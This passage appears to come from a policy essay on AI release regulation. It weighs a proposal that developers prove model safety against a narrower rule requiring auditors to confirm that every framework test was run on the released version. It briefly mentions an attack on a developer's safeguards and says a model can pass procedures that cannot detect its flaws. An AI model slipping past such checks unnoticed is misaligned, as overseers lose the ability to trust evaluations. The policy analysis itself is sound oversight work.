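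The Belfer Center's findings give this view some support, since companies left no public record of a specific response to most of the significant risks that outsiders had already documented. But nobody yet knows how to prove that a very capable model is safe. Barnett and Thiergart accept that many of the assumptions cannot be well justified at present, so their rule could halt much of the industry's work. People who think the models are dangerous enough to justify a halt would see it as the purpose of the rule, while others would see the rule as a ban presented as a standard of evidence.

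A narrower power to block releases seems workable sooner. The law could forbid a launch until an independent auditor has confirmed from the records that the developer finished every test in its framework on the version going on sale, and that a named executive compared the results with the thresholds. The auditor would not judge whether the results were good enough, so no one would need to agree on a pass mark, and the check could take only days. It would have caught the late test attack on Norland's safeguards in May and the missing one in November.

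This would need the waiting period before weaker requirements take effect, because otherwise a developer could delete a test and launch the same day. It would probably also need a few duties that no framework can remove, starting with a test of the released version for each danger the law names. It would not answer Barnett and Thiergart's objection, because a model can go through every step of a procedure that cannot detect what is wrong with it.
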